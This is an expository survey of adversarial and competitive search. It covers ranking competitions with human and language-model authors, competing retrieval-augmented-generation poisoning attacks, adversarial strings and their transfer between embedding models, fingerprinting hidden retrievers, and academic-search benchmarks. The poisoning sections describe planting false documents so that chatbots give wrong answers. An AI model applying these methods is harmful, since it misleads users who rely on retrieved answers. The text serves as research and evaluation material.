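With LambdaMART as the ranking function, about two thirds of the documents that won for any of the three phrasings of a query won for all three. With BERT, fewer than 9% did, because its rankings changed much more with the wording.

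Nachimovsky and colleagues also ask whether such a competition can settle down. In their model, an author divides a document's emphasis among m queries, in shares that add up to at most 1. The document's score for a query rises with its share up to a peak p and falls beyond it. The author's payoff is the number of queries for which the document ranks first. An equilibrium is a set of documents that no author can improve on by changing only their own. With n authors and more queries than authors, an equilibrium exists exactly when

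p ≤ 1 / ⌈2m/n − 1⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For two authors and three queries, the limit is 1/2. Suppose that more emphasis always helps, so p is 1 and no equilibrium exists. If the first author writes a balanced document (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the second can win two queries with (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first can then win two with (0, 0.6, 0.4), the second replies with (0.4, 0, 0.6), the first answers with (0.5, 0.5, 0), and there is always another winning reply.

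In this model, an equilibrium always exists when there are at least as many authors as queries. The students' games had five authors and three queries, so the model does not predict endless change for them. However, the model assumes a ranking function with a single peak, and neither ranking function in the games has one. The winning documents did keep changing, but perhaps only because authors who had won one query were still working on the other two.

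A search engine can discourage copying by diversifying its results, so that a near-copy of the top document no longer ranks just below it. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) reports that diversification can reduce such herding but, in quite a few cases, does not produce a stable state. Without one, authors would keep rewriting their documents in response to the rankings.

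### Language models as players

More recent competitions have used embedding search. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) entered GPT-4o in games ranked by the cosine between E5 embeddings. Its prompt contained past rankings and asked for edits that kept the document very similar to the original. In replays of an earlier competition between students, whose next documents were already fixed, two versions of the bot achieved 24% and 34% of the greatest possible rise in rank. In live games they achieved 10% and 5%, compared with 3% and −1% for the students they faced. The live figures may be lower because the opponents could respond, but the replays also left out documents already ranked first, which could not rise. Crowd workers judged 80% of the bots' live documents relevant, compared with about 65% of the students'.

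In *CSP* (2025), Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues replaced all the human players with small open language models and ran games of 30 rounds. The models' documents lost more variety than the students' did, even though the prompt discouraged copying. Part of this loss may come from the design, because all the players in a game used the same language model and differed only in their assigned persona. The choice of language model affected the course of the competition more than the choice of ranking function. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) lists studies that found copying among humans, among language models, and in competitions that mixed the two.

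A language model can also learn to compete from rankings alone, without seeing scores or the ranking function's weights. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) simulated competitions, collected the highest- and lowest-ranked document from each round, and trained a model to be more likely to write texts like the first and less likely to write texts like the second. They chose Mistral, the weakest of four models before training. After training, it ranked first in 60% of rounds against untrained players based on other models, while the best of those players ranked first in 11%. Chance alone would give each player 20%. When Mistral was trained instead on separate rewrites of a document, with no competition between rounds, its share rose to only 29%.

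The trained player kept an advantage under most ranking functions it had not trained on. After training with Contriever, it won 50% of rounds ranked by an unsupervised version of E5 and 58% of rounds ranked by BM25. After training with that version of E5, it won only 28% of rounds ranked by Contriever, not significantly more than its best rival's 25%. Its advantage still transferred much better than that of gradient-optimised passages usually does, probably because the player learned to write text that is more relevant to the query. Crowd workers judged its documents significantly more relevant than its rivals' in the first round, which supports this explanation. By round 30 its lead had shrunk, as the untrained players had moved towards similar documents.

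### Attackers against each other

Attackers who plant false documents may also have rivals, for example when two parties want a chatbot to give different answers about an election. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated this with seven methods in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In each round, two or more attackers plant documents for the same question, each promoting a different wrong answer. The system retrieves documents, and a language model answers from them. An attacker wins if the model gives that attacker's answer. The rounds repeat with the wrong answers reassigned, so that no method benefits from having a more believable answer.

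The table compares each method's result when used alone with its average result in random rounds against rivals. CorpusPoison is Zhong and colleagues' method. The retrieval columns give F1, which is 1 when the system retrieves all of a method's planted documents and nothing else.

| Method | Success alone | Success against rivals | Retrieval alone | Retrieval against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
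| GASLITE | 87.2% | 57.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 84.2% | 12.3% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 73.8% | 7.6% | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| AdvDecoding | 49.0% | 10.6% | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| CorpusPoison | 41.4% | 6.2% | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| ContentPoison | 36.0% | 0.8% | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| GARAG | 7.0% | 0.6% | 0.63 | 0.02 |

Some decline is unavoidable, because if five attackers want five different answers and the system gives one, their average success cannot exceed 20%. But the attacks declined by very different amounts. White-box PoisonedRAG was only three percentage points behind GASLITE when each attacked alone, but against rivals it won about a fifth as often. Black-box PoisonedRAG easily beat AdvDecoding in the solo tests but consistently lost to it head to head.

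Most of the difference arises in retrieval. A method tested alone only has to outrank ordinary documents, which nearly all of these methods can do. But the language model receives a fixed number of documents, so a rival that scores slightly higher can take all the places. When Chen and colleagues skipped retrieval and put each method's best document directly into the results, GASLITE still won, so its false content was stronger too. Its advantage in retrieval may depend on the settings, because in a separate test with four attackers its F1 fell to about 0.2, below CorpusPoison's.

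To rate the methods, Chen and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each attacker i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

GASLITE's strength is 1.69 and white-box PoisonedRAG's is 0.11, so GASLITE should win 83% of their contests. But one number can't fully describe a method. CorpusPoison's strength of −0.35 implies it should lose to white-box PoisonedRAG 61% of the time, yet Chen and colleagues say it outperforms that method when the two compete. They may be referring to retrieval, where CorpusPoison did better.

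The results were similar when attackers had to prepare for paraphrases instead of the exact question. White-box PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 87.4% when used alone to 7.3% against rivals, and GASLITE's fell from 81.3% to 49.5%.

An attacker can do much better after seeing a rival's documents. When ContentPoison and CorpusPoison planted their documents at the same time, ContentPoison succeeded for 10% of questions. Its success rate was 0% when it went first and 40% when it went second and had access to CorpusPoison's documents. GASLITE, however, outperformed its rivals whichever side went first.

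## Judging an entry against several models

The Kaggle contest scored every guess with a single embedding model, and the winner gained up to 0.05 from a string that exploited how that model treats one token. An adversarial query that defeats one search system can also depend on a quirk in one model, in which case it is not evidence of a weakness in embedding search generally. Organisers can check for this by trying every entry on several models, but then they need a fair way to combine the results.

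The better of two methods can also depend on the target. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried to promote unrelated toxic statements for about 50 known queries. They compared copying the query into the passage with using the gradient-based program of Zhong and colleagues. The table shows how often each method got the passage into the top ten.

| Model | Copied query | Zhong and colleagues' program |
|---|---|---|
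| Contriever | 96.1% | 49.0% |
| E5 | 58.8% | 35.3% |
| GTR-T5 | 56.9% | 27.5% |
| Arctic | 90.2% | 100% |
| Contriever-MS | 58.8% | 72.5% |
| mMPNet | 45.1% | 98.0% |
| MiniLM | 33.3% | 100% |
| aMPNet | 33.3% | 100% |
| ANCE | 30.6% | 100% |

A contest judged by Contriever alone would have found copying far better, and one judged by MiniLM would have found the opposite.

The program made new passages for each model, so its column doesn't show whether a passage made for one model works on another. Copying the query doesn't involve a model, but it reached the top ten for at least 30.6% of the queries on every model. A trick that relies on something all the models share, such as a tendency to rank text higher when it repeats the query, can work on models the attacker has never seen.

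### Strings that work on one model only

Strings optimised to match one model's vector for a query mostly fail on other models. Gupta and colleagues built strings against each of three independently trained models, then ran them unchanged on the other two. The table shows how often the real query's top result still ranked first.

| Test set | Built against | Run on BGE-base | Run on Qwen3-0.6B | Run on Jina v5 Nano |
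|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | BGE-base | 53.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| SciFact | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 7.0% |
| SciFact | Jina v5 Nano | 1.4% | 10.3% | 63.8% |
| CLINC150 | BGE-base | 89.1% | 8.5% | 18.7% |
| CLINC150 | Qwen3-0.6B | 2.3% | 82.7% | 9.7% |
| CLINC150 | Jina v5 Nano | 4.6% | 10.3% | 90.1% |

How well strings transfer between two models also depends on which model they were built against. On CLINC150, strings built against BGE-base kept the top result on Jina four times as often as strings built against Jina did on BGE-base.

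Chance does not explain the little transfer that occurred. Random strings kept the top result first for none of the SciFact claims with any of the three models, and for about 1% of the CLINC150 requests. The transfer supports the idea that the adversarial strings contain traces of the query's words, since fragments of those words would help on any model. It could also occur because models trained on similar text respond similarly to the same odd fragments.

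Transfer looks better on MemBench, a test of memory for chat assistants, where strings kept the top result in another model's first five for 35.7% to 42.1% of questions. But each question has its own collection of only 8 to 193 records, and five records chosen at random from eight would include the top result 62.5% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues didn't test strings optimised against several models at once. An entrant judged by several models would probably try that first, for example by maximising their average cosine, so the table may understate what a determined entrant could do. Ben-Tov and Sharif didn't design GASLITE to transfer between models, and its success on the Harry Potter novels was against the same embedding model they had used to make the passages.

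### Tokens designed to transfer

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, designed an attack for a target that the attacker can neither inspect nor query. The aim is to hide a document by adding ten tokens to the end, without knowing what people will search for. The attacker works on a substitute model, in this case Qwen1.5-4B:

1. A language model reads the document and writes several queries that it could answer.
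2. The program changes the ten added tokens to lower the document's similarity to whichever of those queries is nearest.
3. It changes the queries to bring them closer to the document again.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

If g is the substitute model and X stands for any text on the document's subject, the program is looking for the altered document d′ that achieves

min over d′ of max over X of sim(g(d′), g(X))

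Because the queries keep moving, tokens that work against only a few particular wordings should not survive.

Li and colleagues altered every relevant document in four subjects of BRIGHT, a difficult search benchmark, and tested seven retrievers. They also had a language model write a few words intended to lower each document's rank, and in this case they gave the model the real query. The table shows average recall@50.

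| Retriever | Original documents | With optimised tokens | With words from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2% | 37.5% | 49.4% |
| E5-Mistral | 39.6% | 35.4% | 43.7% |
| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | 45.7% |
| SFR-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% | 46.2% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9% | 39.9% | 45.9% |
| Granite R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.2% |

The optimised tokens lowered recall most on Qwen1.5-7B, a larger model from the same family as the substitute, where it fell by 15% of its original value. On the other models it fell by 1% to 11%. A standard gradient attack on the same substitute lowered recall on Qwen1.5-7B only to 42.4%, even though it had access to the real query, so designing for transfer helped.

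A shared brand name is not enough, since Qwen3 hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that Qwen3's developers may have trained it to resist inserted text.

Much of the result on Qwen1.5-7B comes from how the program compares texts. It uses the vectors of their separate words, taken from the substitute's first layer, instead of their final embeddings. When Li and colleagues used final embeddings, average recall on Qwen1.5-7B fell only to 43.4%, compared with 37.5% for word vectors. The same choice changed recall by about one percentage point on Jina and less than half a point on EmbeddingGemma, probably because the two Qwen1.5 models represent individual words similarly and the other models don't.

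They also offer a theorem to explain transfer. Good retrievers place texts on the same subject close together, so if the tokens push a document out of its subject on the substitute, they should do so on the target too. However, the proof assumes that a document the substitute places outside its subject really is outside it. To a reader, the document is still about the same subject, with ten strange tokens at the end, and a good target model might still place it with that subject, so the theorem doesn't establish that the attack transfers.

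The words from the language model raised recall on all seven retrievers, the opposite of the intended effect, probably because the language model wrote about the subject of the query. Copied queries in the first table and the trained player in the ranking competitions also kept much of their effect on other models. Text related to the query seems to transfer well, while text tuned to one model's vectors transfers only to closely related models.

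### Why cosines have to become ranks

Raw similarity scores aren't comparable across models, so organisers need a common scale before combining results. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, unrelated statements had an average cosine of 0.685 with the queries on E5 but never reached the top ten. On Arctic, passages with the query copied in averaged only 0.635 but reached the top ten for 90.2% of queries. On ANCE, which uses dot products, unrelated statements averaged 698 and passages with the query copied in averaged 710.

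Subtracting a fixed baseline for each model would not solve the problem, because a model's baseline can vary between datasets. For Qwen3, Gupta and colleagues measured an average cosine between random strings and real queries of 0.196 on SciFact and 0.600 on CLINC150. A threshold of 0.5 would reject typical random strings on SciFact but accept them on CLINC150.

Ranks are easier to compare across models. If every model searches the same collection, a relevant document's fall from 1st to 40th is the same loss to the user whichever model produced it. Organisers also need the starting rank, because if a model already ranked the document 40th, the entry did not cause the failure. For an entry that alters an existing query, the starting rank is the document's rank for the original query. For a new question, a tester can write a plain version and check that each model returns correct results for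 it.

### The mean, the minimum and the count

Suppose an entry's score on a model is the share of relevant documents it removes from the first ten results, so 0 means no effect and 1 means no relevant documents are left. Entry A scores 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0 on three models, and entry B scores 0.6 on each.

| Rule | Entry A | Entry B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.60 | A |
| Minimum | 0.0 | 0.6 | B |
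| Number of models above 0.5 | 2 | 3 | B |

An entry's mean score across the panel is its expected score on a model drawn at random from that panel. A gain of 0.1 on any model raises the mean by the same amount, so entrants will concentrate on the easiest targets. These can be very easy to attack, as Contriever was for GASLITE.

Scoring an entry by its lowest score across the models forces entrants to work on whichever model they fool least. This rewards entries that exploit weaknesses all the models share, but an entry that fails against one model scores zero, however well it does against the others. If no entry fools that model, the contest has no winner.

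The count limits the influence of any one model, but it depends on the threshold. If the threshold were 0.7, A would still fool two models and B would fool none. The count also doesn't reward improvement above the threshold, so an entry with 0.51 on each model would tie with B. For a contest about search in general, the count with the mean as a tie-breaker seems a reasonable compromise if the organisers fix the threshold in advance.

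The choice of models can matter as much as the rule. If the first two models in the example were versions of the same one, A's success on both would be closer to one success than two. Averaging A's scores on those two first leaves it with scores of 0.95 and 0.0. Their mean is 0.475, so B wins under the mean as well.

A panel should also contain more than one kind of search system. On SciFact, the strings built against BGE-base kept the top result first for 53.0% of claims, but for 2.7% after an independent cross-encoder reordered the first 100 results. A panel of only single-vector models would not show that difference.

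### Designs from other contests

Three contests outside search have designs that could be reused here. A challenge for driving models at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, tested entries on a hidden model in its second phase. Entrants can't tune their work to a model they don't have, so a hidden model gives a fairer estimate than a public one of how well an entry transfers to other models. But with only one hidden model, an entry could fail because of that model's peculiarities, just as it may have succeeded elsewhere because of another model's.

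For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions for language models, a question advanced only if all five test models failed to answer it. This is the minimum rule with only two possible scores, right and wrong. It is simple to explain and prevents contributors from winning with a question that only one model fails, but it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure.

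In InCrediblAE, a 2024 shared task, entrants altered texts to make programs misjudge the texts' credibility. The score combined success with closeness to the original text, and human judges then assessed the entries. Without the closeness requirement, an entrant could have succeeded by replacing the text with something else. A search contest has the same problem, since an entrant can keep the relevant documents out of the results by asking about another subject.

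### Sensible queries and correct documents

Someone has to decide whether an entry is valid. For a readable question, they must judge whether a real person might ask it and which documents answer it.

Software can help with the first decision by removing obvious gibberish. An off-the-shelf detector tested by Gupta and colleagues rejected all the optimised strings it was given but only 1.0% to 4.4% of natural queries. But entrants would adapt. Ben-Tov and Sharif added a reward for fluency to GASLITE, and one resulting passage contains the words "A sandwich sandwich is a dessert filling". A language model may rate that sentence as plausible enough, but a person can see that it makes no sense. For academic search, the judges should be people who use the literature, because a phrase that looks strange to an outsider may be ordinary in medicine.

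The second decision affects the scores more directly. If the entrant names the wrong document as the answer, a good search system will rank that document low and appear to have failed. A rule that accepts a query only if every model fails makes this worse. Suppose entrants submit 1,000 queries, and 50 of them have a wrong answer. All the models appear to fail on 45 of those 50 and actually fail on 50 of the 950 sound queries. The contest then accepts 95 queries, and 45 of them (47%) are faulty, compared with 5% of the submissions.

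Judges can reduce this risk by reading the documents that the models ranked first as well as the one the entrant named. Some of those documents may answer the question, in which case the models that ranked them first were right. At least two people should judge the documents without knowing whether the entrant or a model chose each one. If they disagree about what the question means, the organisers should probably reject it.

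### Test sets made from failures

Even when every query is valid, selecting queries that certain models fail biases the test set against those models. Suppose two models each find the right document for 80% of queries and their failures are unrelated. If a tester starts with 1,000 queries and keeps the 200 that the first model fails, the first model scores 0% on the new test set and the second scores 80%, even though the models are equally good.

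In practice, the two models fail on some of the same queries, so the second would usually score less than 80%. The bias then extends to models that resemble the first, perhaps because they share training data or a base model. A newer model could look much better just because it fails on different queries.

Selecting queries with several models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but it still puts those models at a disadvantage. Organisers can leave them out of the final comparison or report their scores separately. They can also set aside a random sample of valid queries before the selection. The selected queries show what kinds of failure exist, while the random sample shows how common failures are among the submissions. Neither shows how often searches fail for ordinary users, who are not trying to defeat the system.

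### Working out which model is hidden

Hiding the target model helps only until someone identifies it. Research published in July 2026 found that tailored queries can reveal which embedding model a hidden system uses. The tester finds queries on which the candidate models disagree and checks which model's results match the system's. If each query splits the remaining candidates in half, four queries are enough to pick out one model from 16.

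An entrant who has the contest's documents can prepare such queries by running every candidate model on those documents. An entrant without them could instead use strings like those of Gupta and colleagues. The entrant makes a string whose embedding under one candidate model is close to that of a real query, then sends both the string and the query to the hidden system. If the system uses that model, it will often return the same top result for both.

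On SciFact, strings made for BGE-base keep the top result first 53.0% of the time on BGE-base and at most 2.8% of the time on the other two models tested. Suppose an entrant tries ten of these strings on a hidden model and concludes that it is BGE-base if at least three work. If the strings succeed or fail independently, the entrant would recognise BGE-base about 96% of the time and mistake either of the other models for it only about 0.2% of the time. Hiding the target model is useful because strings transfer poorly between models, but that poor transfer also makes the target easy to identify.

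This works only if the hidden model or a close relative is among the candidates. A reranker would also interfere, because it takes the string itself as input and often changes the top result. A private model or one with extra training would be harder to identify, though the entrant might still find a relative similar enough to be useful, as Qwen1.5-4B was for Qwen1.5-7B.

Keeping the model's name secret is weak protection if entrants can send queries to the model. If the contest also returns a precise score for each attempt, entrants don't need the name, because they can keep whichever changes raise the score. Organisers can limit the number of attempts, give only rough scores, or run the hidden model only after all entries are final.

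The organisers could also avoid the need for secrecy by publishing a list of 20 varied models and drawing three by lottery after the deadline. Entrants could test on any of the 20, but the only safe preparation would be to find queries that work on most of them.

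## What adversarial tests of academic search have found

Researchers usually search through services such as Google Scholar rather than with an embedding model alone. Each service has its own collection of papers and its own way of ranking them, so when a service fails a test, the embedding model may not be the cause.

Missing a relevant result matters more in academic search than in most other kinds of search. Someone looking for a recipe needs only one good result, but a systematic review, which combines the studies on a question, needs every relevant study. Suppose four trials of vitamin D each found 10% fewer fractures and a fifth found 20% more. A review that gave the trials equal weight would find an average reduction of 4%, or 10% if its search missed the fifth trial.

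A relevant paper also has to match more than the subject of a search. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts computer-science searches by whether they specify a method, an experimental setting, a comparison or the boundaries of a field. Papers that differ in these ways can have very similar abstracts. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (Yoo, 2026) notes that papers on different drugs can look almost identical to an embedding model because so many use words such as "inhibitor", "receptor" and "pathway".

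### Which services use embeddings

*Literature discovery with natural language queries* (Kiepura, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes Google Scholar as mainly a keyword search. According to the paper, Semantic Scholar finds many candidates and then reranks them by meaning, while Elicit, a search service for researchers, relies on semantic similarity. The paper classes Consensus as a chatbot that answers from sources.

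Elicit, which calls its own product semantic search, compared several search services. It sent full questions to Consensus and to the semantic search of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers. It sent keywords to Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex's other search.

"Semantic search" usually means comparing embeddings. But Elicit and Consensus are closed-source, so outsiders can't tell how much their rankings depend on embeddings rather than on keywords or a reranker.

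### Nine platforms and sixty precise questions

Kiepura and colleagues wrote 60 questions with exact conditions, which they expected to suit traditional search engines better than language models. For the first 30, they chose a subject and a publisher, then added conditions until the publisher's own search engine found only one to five papers, which became the targets. One question was to find papers on black holes or dark matter that Yuriy Portnov published in a particular physics journal from 2010 to 2020, excluding 2013.

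The other 30 questions combine keywords that rarely occur in the same paper, such as "connectomics", "entropy maximization" and "diffusion tensor imaging". Any paper containing all of a question's keywords counts as correct.

In the table, precision is the share of returned papers that were correct. "Translated" means a language model first turned the question into a structured query.

| Platform | Precision, exact conditions | Recall, exact conditions | Precision, rare keywords | Recall, rare keywords |
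|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Consensus | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Floatz | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Zeta-Alpha | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Perplexity | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| SciLit | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| SciLit, translated | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Semantic Scholar | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
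| Semantic Scholar, translated | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Google Scholar | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Google Scholar, translated | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Most platforms returned many false positives. Elicit found 41% of the targets in the first set, but only 8% of the papers it returned were targets. Long result lists partly explain the low precision, since a platform that always returns ten papers can't exceed 10% precision on a question with one target. Across all the platforms, Kiepura and colleagues found only one invented paper, which Perplexity returned.

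Translation helped all three platforms that accept structured queries. For the Portnov question, the language model put the author, the journal and the range of years into separate fields, excluded 2013 and joined the two subjects with "or". Semantic Scholar gained less than the other two, probably because its interface doesn't support exclusions or a choice between journals, so the translation had to drop or change those conditions.

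Google Scholar was already a keyword search when it scored 0.03, so these gains don't show that keyword search is better than embedding search. The translation removed instructions such as "show me publications by", which are useless as search terms, and turned the conditions into filters. A database can check authors and years exactly, whereas a single vector stores them along with everything else about the paper.

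The second set of questions also favours literal search, because a paper that uses a synonym for one of the keywords counts as wrong. Even so, adding accurate words to a question could make literal search worse. When Kiepura and colleagues added the field and topic to these questions, Google Scholar's precision fell from 0.64 to 0.56 and Zeta-Alpha's from 0.60 to 0.52.

The study dates from July 2025 and used only the free versions of the platforms, so its scores may not describe the current services.

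### The right subfield but a different line of research

Yoo used citations to test whether papers with similar embeddings belong to the same line of research. The test covered 1.6 million papers, 200,000 from each of eight fields. Yoo embedded each paper's title and abstract with four models, then checked whether the paper and its nearest neighbours belonged to the same group.

To define the groups, Yoo built a network of 3.58 million papers. Two papers are linked if one cites the other, if they share at least three references, or if at least three other papers cite both. The weight of a link based on shared references is

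w(a, b) = |R(a) ∩ R(b)| / √(|R(a)| · |R(b)|)

where R(a) is the set of papers that a cites. If one paper has 50 references, another has 32 and they share 8, the weight is 8/40, or 0.2. A program then divides the network into groups so as to maximise

Σ [ e − γ · n(n − 1)/2 ]

where the sum runs over the groups, e is the total weight of the links inside a group and n is its number of papers. Since n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, a group adds to the total only if its average weight per pair is above γ. With γ = 0.0001, the program found 73,477 groups, which Yoo calls subfields. Dividing the larger subfields again with γ = 0.01 gave 328,738 groups, which Yoo calls research agendas.

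| Model | Neighbours in the same subfield | Neighbours with the same agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding | 52.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.9% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.3% | 17.8% |
| SPECTER2 | 44.7% | 15.2% |

One example was a paper on ultraviolet spectra of Herbig Ae/Be stars, which are young and still contracting. All ten of its nearest neighbours with Qwen3-8B were about these stars, but only one had the same agenda. The others included X-ray and infrared studies, which belong to separate research programmes.

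SPECTER2 did worst even though its developers trained it on citations. Yoo suggests that most citations connect papers on the same broad topic, so a model trained on them learns little about narrower research agendas.

Yoo concludes that eight of every ten retrieved papers are off-agenda, but this may overstate the problem. The paper's formula measures the match at a single rank, so the 21% match rate may apply only to the tenth result. The nearest neighbour shared the agenda 36% to 44% of the time, and the average over the first ten results would fall between these rates.

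Many agendas are also too small to fill ten places. Yoo's search pool contains less than half of the network's papers, so an agenda of ten papers has only four or five in the pool. Agenda size may also explain part of the difference between fields. With Gemini, the match rate was 11.5% in biomedicine and 32.2% in physics. Yoo's figures for chance matches imply that the average biomedical paper shares its agenda with about 17 others in the pool, compared with about 91 for the average physics paper.

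Yoo's first explanation is instead that physics has more distinctive vocabulary. But a word count in the paper's appendix shows the opposite, with 22.2% of biomedical vocabulary unique to one agenda, compared with 5.7% in physics. Yoo then suggests that models are better at distinguishing combinations of ideas than names for the same kind of thing, such as the drugs doxorubicin and paclitaxel.

Keyword search had a similar problem. On 80 descriptions of research agendas, BM25's first result had the right agenda 39.3% of the time, compared with 50.6% for Gemini. When Yoo reordered BM25's first 1,000 results by how often they cited one another, the first result was right 59.6% of the time. Citations evidently contain information that the abstracts don't, but this comparison favours citations because they also defined the right answers.

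### Finding the papers that research builds on

Embedding models had performed much better on an earlier benchmark, *LitSearch* (Ajith, Xia and colleagues, 2024), which has 597 questions about papers on machine learning and language processing. GPT-4 wrote some from paragraphs that cite a paper, and researchers wrote the rest about their own papers. On the questions with only a few correct answers, the best embedding model put 74.8% of the right papers in its first five results, compared with 50.0% for BM25. Commercial search tools reached at most 42.8%, though they search far more papers than the 64,183 in the benchmark.

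Ajith and colleagues discarded GPT-4's questions if they shared too many words with the title of the right paper, which made the test harder for BM25. But the embedding model also outscored BM25 on the questions researchers wrote, 82.5% to 62.6%. These questions describe what a paper is about, and embedding models are good at matching descriptions.

*LINEAGE* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is one of two benchmarks from 2026 that define relevance by how researchers used a paper. It links two papers if one used the other's method as a baseline for comparison. A language model extracted these links from papers at 17 AI conferences. The benchmark has eight queries for each of 10,000 papers, based on the paper's title, topic, background or method. A result counts as correct if a chain of links connects it to that paper. The best embedding model found 30.6% of the correct papers in its first 20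 results, compared with 22.1% for BM25.

All the systems that searched the benchmark's own collection averaged 28.4% recall for papers one link away, 14.0% for two links and 6.7% for three. The embedding models reached 39.7% recall with queries made from a paper's title and abstract, but only 7.4% with a few keywords about its method.

Embedding models may be able to recognise methods despite this result. Papers usually serve as baselines for each other because they tackle the same task, which a few method keywords may leave out. None of the eight kinds of query asks for baselines either, so a system could return excellent matches for the words and still score badly.

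*ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had helped, or could have helped, with 207 computer-science projects, and counted the papers they named as relevant. Each query describes a project's open question as it stood at the start, without revealing the solution. The collection contains about 191,000 papers, and each search covers only those available before the project's own paper appeared. The best embedding model, Qwen3-8B, found 48% of the relevant papers in its first 20 results.

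The papers that researchers rejected were at least as similar to the queries as those they credited, both in shared words and in cosine similarity. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that similarity doesn't identify useful papers. However, many of the rejected papers were on the list only because BM25 or Qwen3-8B had ranked them highly, so they had already been selected for similarity to the queries. Kim and colleagues then used Qwen3-8B again to measure the similarity. The selection may also have raised Qwen3-8B's score, since the model had found some of the credited papers.

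Which papers count as right answers also depends partly on who is judging. In a check on one project, co-authors picked only 43% to 60% of the papers that the first author had credited, so a perfect score may not be a sensible target.

Rewriting the queries with a language model did not reliably improve recall. Adding a short continuation to each query raised recall by 0.04 on the projects' central questions and lowered it by 0.05 on narrower ones. Searching with invented abstracts lowered recall by about 0.2. The translation in the nine-platform study worked because it turned stated conditions into filters, but a query about an open research question usually doesn't state any.

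### When repeated searching helps

Search agents, which can send several queries, helped little on these two benchmarks. On ScholarCatalyst, an agent running on GPT-4.1 found 42% of the credited papers in its first 20 results. Kim and colleagues compare this with 48% for Qwen3-8B, but the agent searched with Gemini Embedding 2, which found about 44% on its own. About half of the credited papers never appeared in any of the agents' searches.

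An agent has the highest score in LINEAGE's main results, with a recall of 31.9%. But Wu and colleagues ran it on only 800 of the 80,000 queries, and on those 800 the embedding model it uses scored 32.7% on its own.

Agents did better on ScholarQuest. The best one, PaperScout, found 31.2% of the relevant papers in its first 100 results, compared with 20.6% for embedding search. This is probably because PaperScout could follow references from one paper to another, which the ScholarCatalyst agents could not. But the comparison may overstate PaperScout's advantage, because Pan and colleagues followed citations when they compiled the list of relevant papers, and several of them also developed PaperScout.

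Even the agents did poorly on queries that limited the search to, for example, a particular domain, task and family of models. The best agent found 19.3% of the relevant papers for these queries, compared with 8.7% for embedding search, 1.0% for Google Scholar and 0.2% for Semantic Scholar.

### A keyword search that beat a semantic one

Elicit compared six search systems on 5,486 biomedical questions from BioASQ. For each question, experts had listed enough papers to support an answer, with a median of six. The table shows average recall.

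| System | Input | First 20 results | First 50 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | full question | 48.3% | 60.3% |
| Consensus | full question | 43.4% | not available |
| OpenAlex, keyword | keywords | 36.4% | 47.4% |
| Google Scholar | keywords | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Semantic Scholar | keywords | 31.1% | 39.7% |
| OpenAlex, semantic | full question | 25.8% | 29.9% |

Elicit ran this test and ranked itself first. It published its method, its code and its own search results, but not its competitors'.

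The gap between OpenAlex's two searches is easier to trust, since Elicit has no obvious interest in which one performs better. In the first 50 results, the keyword search had a recall of 0.474 and the semantic search had a recall of 0.299. The semantic search timed out on 595 questions, which Elicit excluded from that search's average. The timeouts can't explain the gap, because even if the semantic search had found every listed paper for all 595 questions, its average would have risen only to 0.375.

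The keyword search had help from a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote nearly all the keyword queries and could add useful terms. For Google Scholar, it turned "Are astronauts in higher risk for developing cancer?" into "astronauts cancer risk space radiation", although the question doesn't mention radiation. A fairer test would also give the rewritten query to the semantic search. The result concerns only OpenAlex's version of semantic search, since Elicit and Consensus received the same full questions and did better than every keyword search.

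Elicit did well on BioASQ and badly in the nine-platform study. The BioASQ test used a newer version of Elicit, but its questions were also very different. A service can be good at finding papers for an expert's ordinary question and still ignore a condition such as "but not 2013".

### Hard questions and diagnostic questions

Most of these benchmarks are hard but not adversarial. LitSearch, ScholarQuest, LINEAGE and ScholarCatalyst collected or generated questions to represent a kind of search, and none of them altered papers to mislead the search systems. In LINEAGE, Wu and colleagues even rewrote a query if an embedding model couldn't use it to find the paper it described. Developers can use a large benchmark of this kind to measure how often a system fails and to compare two systems, but they can't learn from a recall of 48% why the other 52% of papers are missing.

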